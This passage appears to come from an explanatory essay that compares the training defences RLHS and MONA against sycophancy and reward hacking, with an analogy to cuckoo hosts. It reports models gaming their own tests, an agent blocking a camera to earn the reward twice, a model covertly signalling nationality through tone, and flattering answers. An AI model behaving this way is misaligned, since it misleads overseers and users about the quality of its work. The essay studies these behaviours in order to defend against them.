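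When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the true value of its advice fell below zero. Both rose when the ratings were made with hindsight. They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each, in ten shopping scenarios. True value was −1 if a person bought a product that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

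| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, but the chatbots' true value differed greatly, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who relied on immediate ratings wouldn't have noticed how much worse one of them was.

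The setting suited the method, however, because a single fact decided whether a purchase was good or bad, and the researchers revealed that fact in hindsight. Participants also chose from a short list of questions and read replies the chatbots had written in advance. The benefits outside shopping were smaller. On a standard test, the original model's sycophancy rate was 68.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages, as with advice about a career or an illness.

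### Rewarding single steps on foresight

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method, MONA, for tasks with several steps, in which a model can use an early step to make a later one easier to cheat on. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for rewards that arrive later, maximising

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …,

sometimes with less weight on later rewards. MONA trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The model can still work towards distant goals, but only by steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

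In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 1, and the program then scores 1 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total score, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the tests' score alone, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour easy tests, even though the scoring model can't detect the problem.

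After ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests and scored well on them, but its programs did badly on the researchers' hidden tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and better on the hidden ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the result less typical of real training. In the loan task, a model trained with MONA decided about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality hardly affected its decisions.

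In a third experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but by blocking the camera, the agent could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath reports, from data the DeepMind team released, that agents cheated this way 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

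That success depended on perfect approval, which the researchers had computed from an agent that already behaved as they wanted. Heath replaced it with approval from a model trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, and the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that MONA works with imperfect approval.

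MONA doesn't help with sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts took for a blunder until it won the game. In January 2025 they considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems and offered it as preparation for more capable ones.

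Hindsight feedback bases the rating on outcomes, which MONA excludes. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which a separate, unchanging model read the rewritten text and made a decision, and approval depended on that decision. The trained model learned to signal nationality to that model through tone, and the cheating returned. The simulated customer in RLHS has a similar role to the separate model, but influencing a customer's choice is harmless if it leads to a better purchase. Hindsight feedback therefore suits advice that people act on themselves, while MONA suits long tasks in which the model's own early steps could corrupt the outcome.

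### Choosing between defences

Birds often depend on a late defence because earlier ones have failed. When Attisano placed a model cuckoo near fan-tailed gerygone nests, some pairs attacked it, but cuckoos had parasitised those pairs as often as pairs that did not attack. The gerygones also removed artificial eggs but accept real cuckoo eggs, so their last chance to reject a cuckoo is after it hatches. Grim describes the opposite case. Hosts that reject most cuckoo eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so selection gives them little ability to recognise one.

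Developers can strengthen early and late defences together, and several of the defences compared here compensate for each other's weaknesses. Demonstrations make honest answers common enough to reward, reliable checks identify which answers to reward, and moderate optimisation pressure limits the damage when the checks are wrong.

| Countermeasure | Counterpart in training | Does it carry over? |
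|---|---|---|
| Ignore exaggeration | No extra reward for flattery or false confidence | Partly: it stops rewarding exaggeration but can't make a dishonest base policy honest |
| Respond early to modest signals | Honest demonstrations, and credit for partly honest answers | In principle, though not through satiation as in chicks |
| Rely on cues that are hard to fake | Hidden tests, proof checkers and other checkable outcomes | Yes, where a reliable check exists and the model can't influence it |
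| Make false signals costly | Penalties for the false answers that evaluators catch | Only if evaluators catch false answers more often than they wrongly penalise honest ones |
| Limit the response | Less optimisation pressure | Yes against extreme scoring errors, but weakly against sycophancy and at some cost in usefulness |
| Reject the signaller | Withholding or withdrawing a model | Yes, if the test stays out of training |
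| Rate after the consequences | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) | Not available to parents; promising for advice with outcomes that are easy to simulate |
| Reward single steps on foresight | MONA | Not available to parents; works against multi-step cheating in small experiments, but not against sycophancy |
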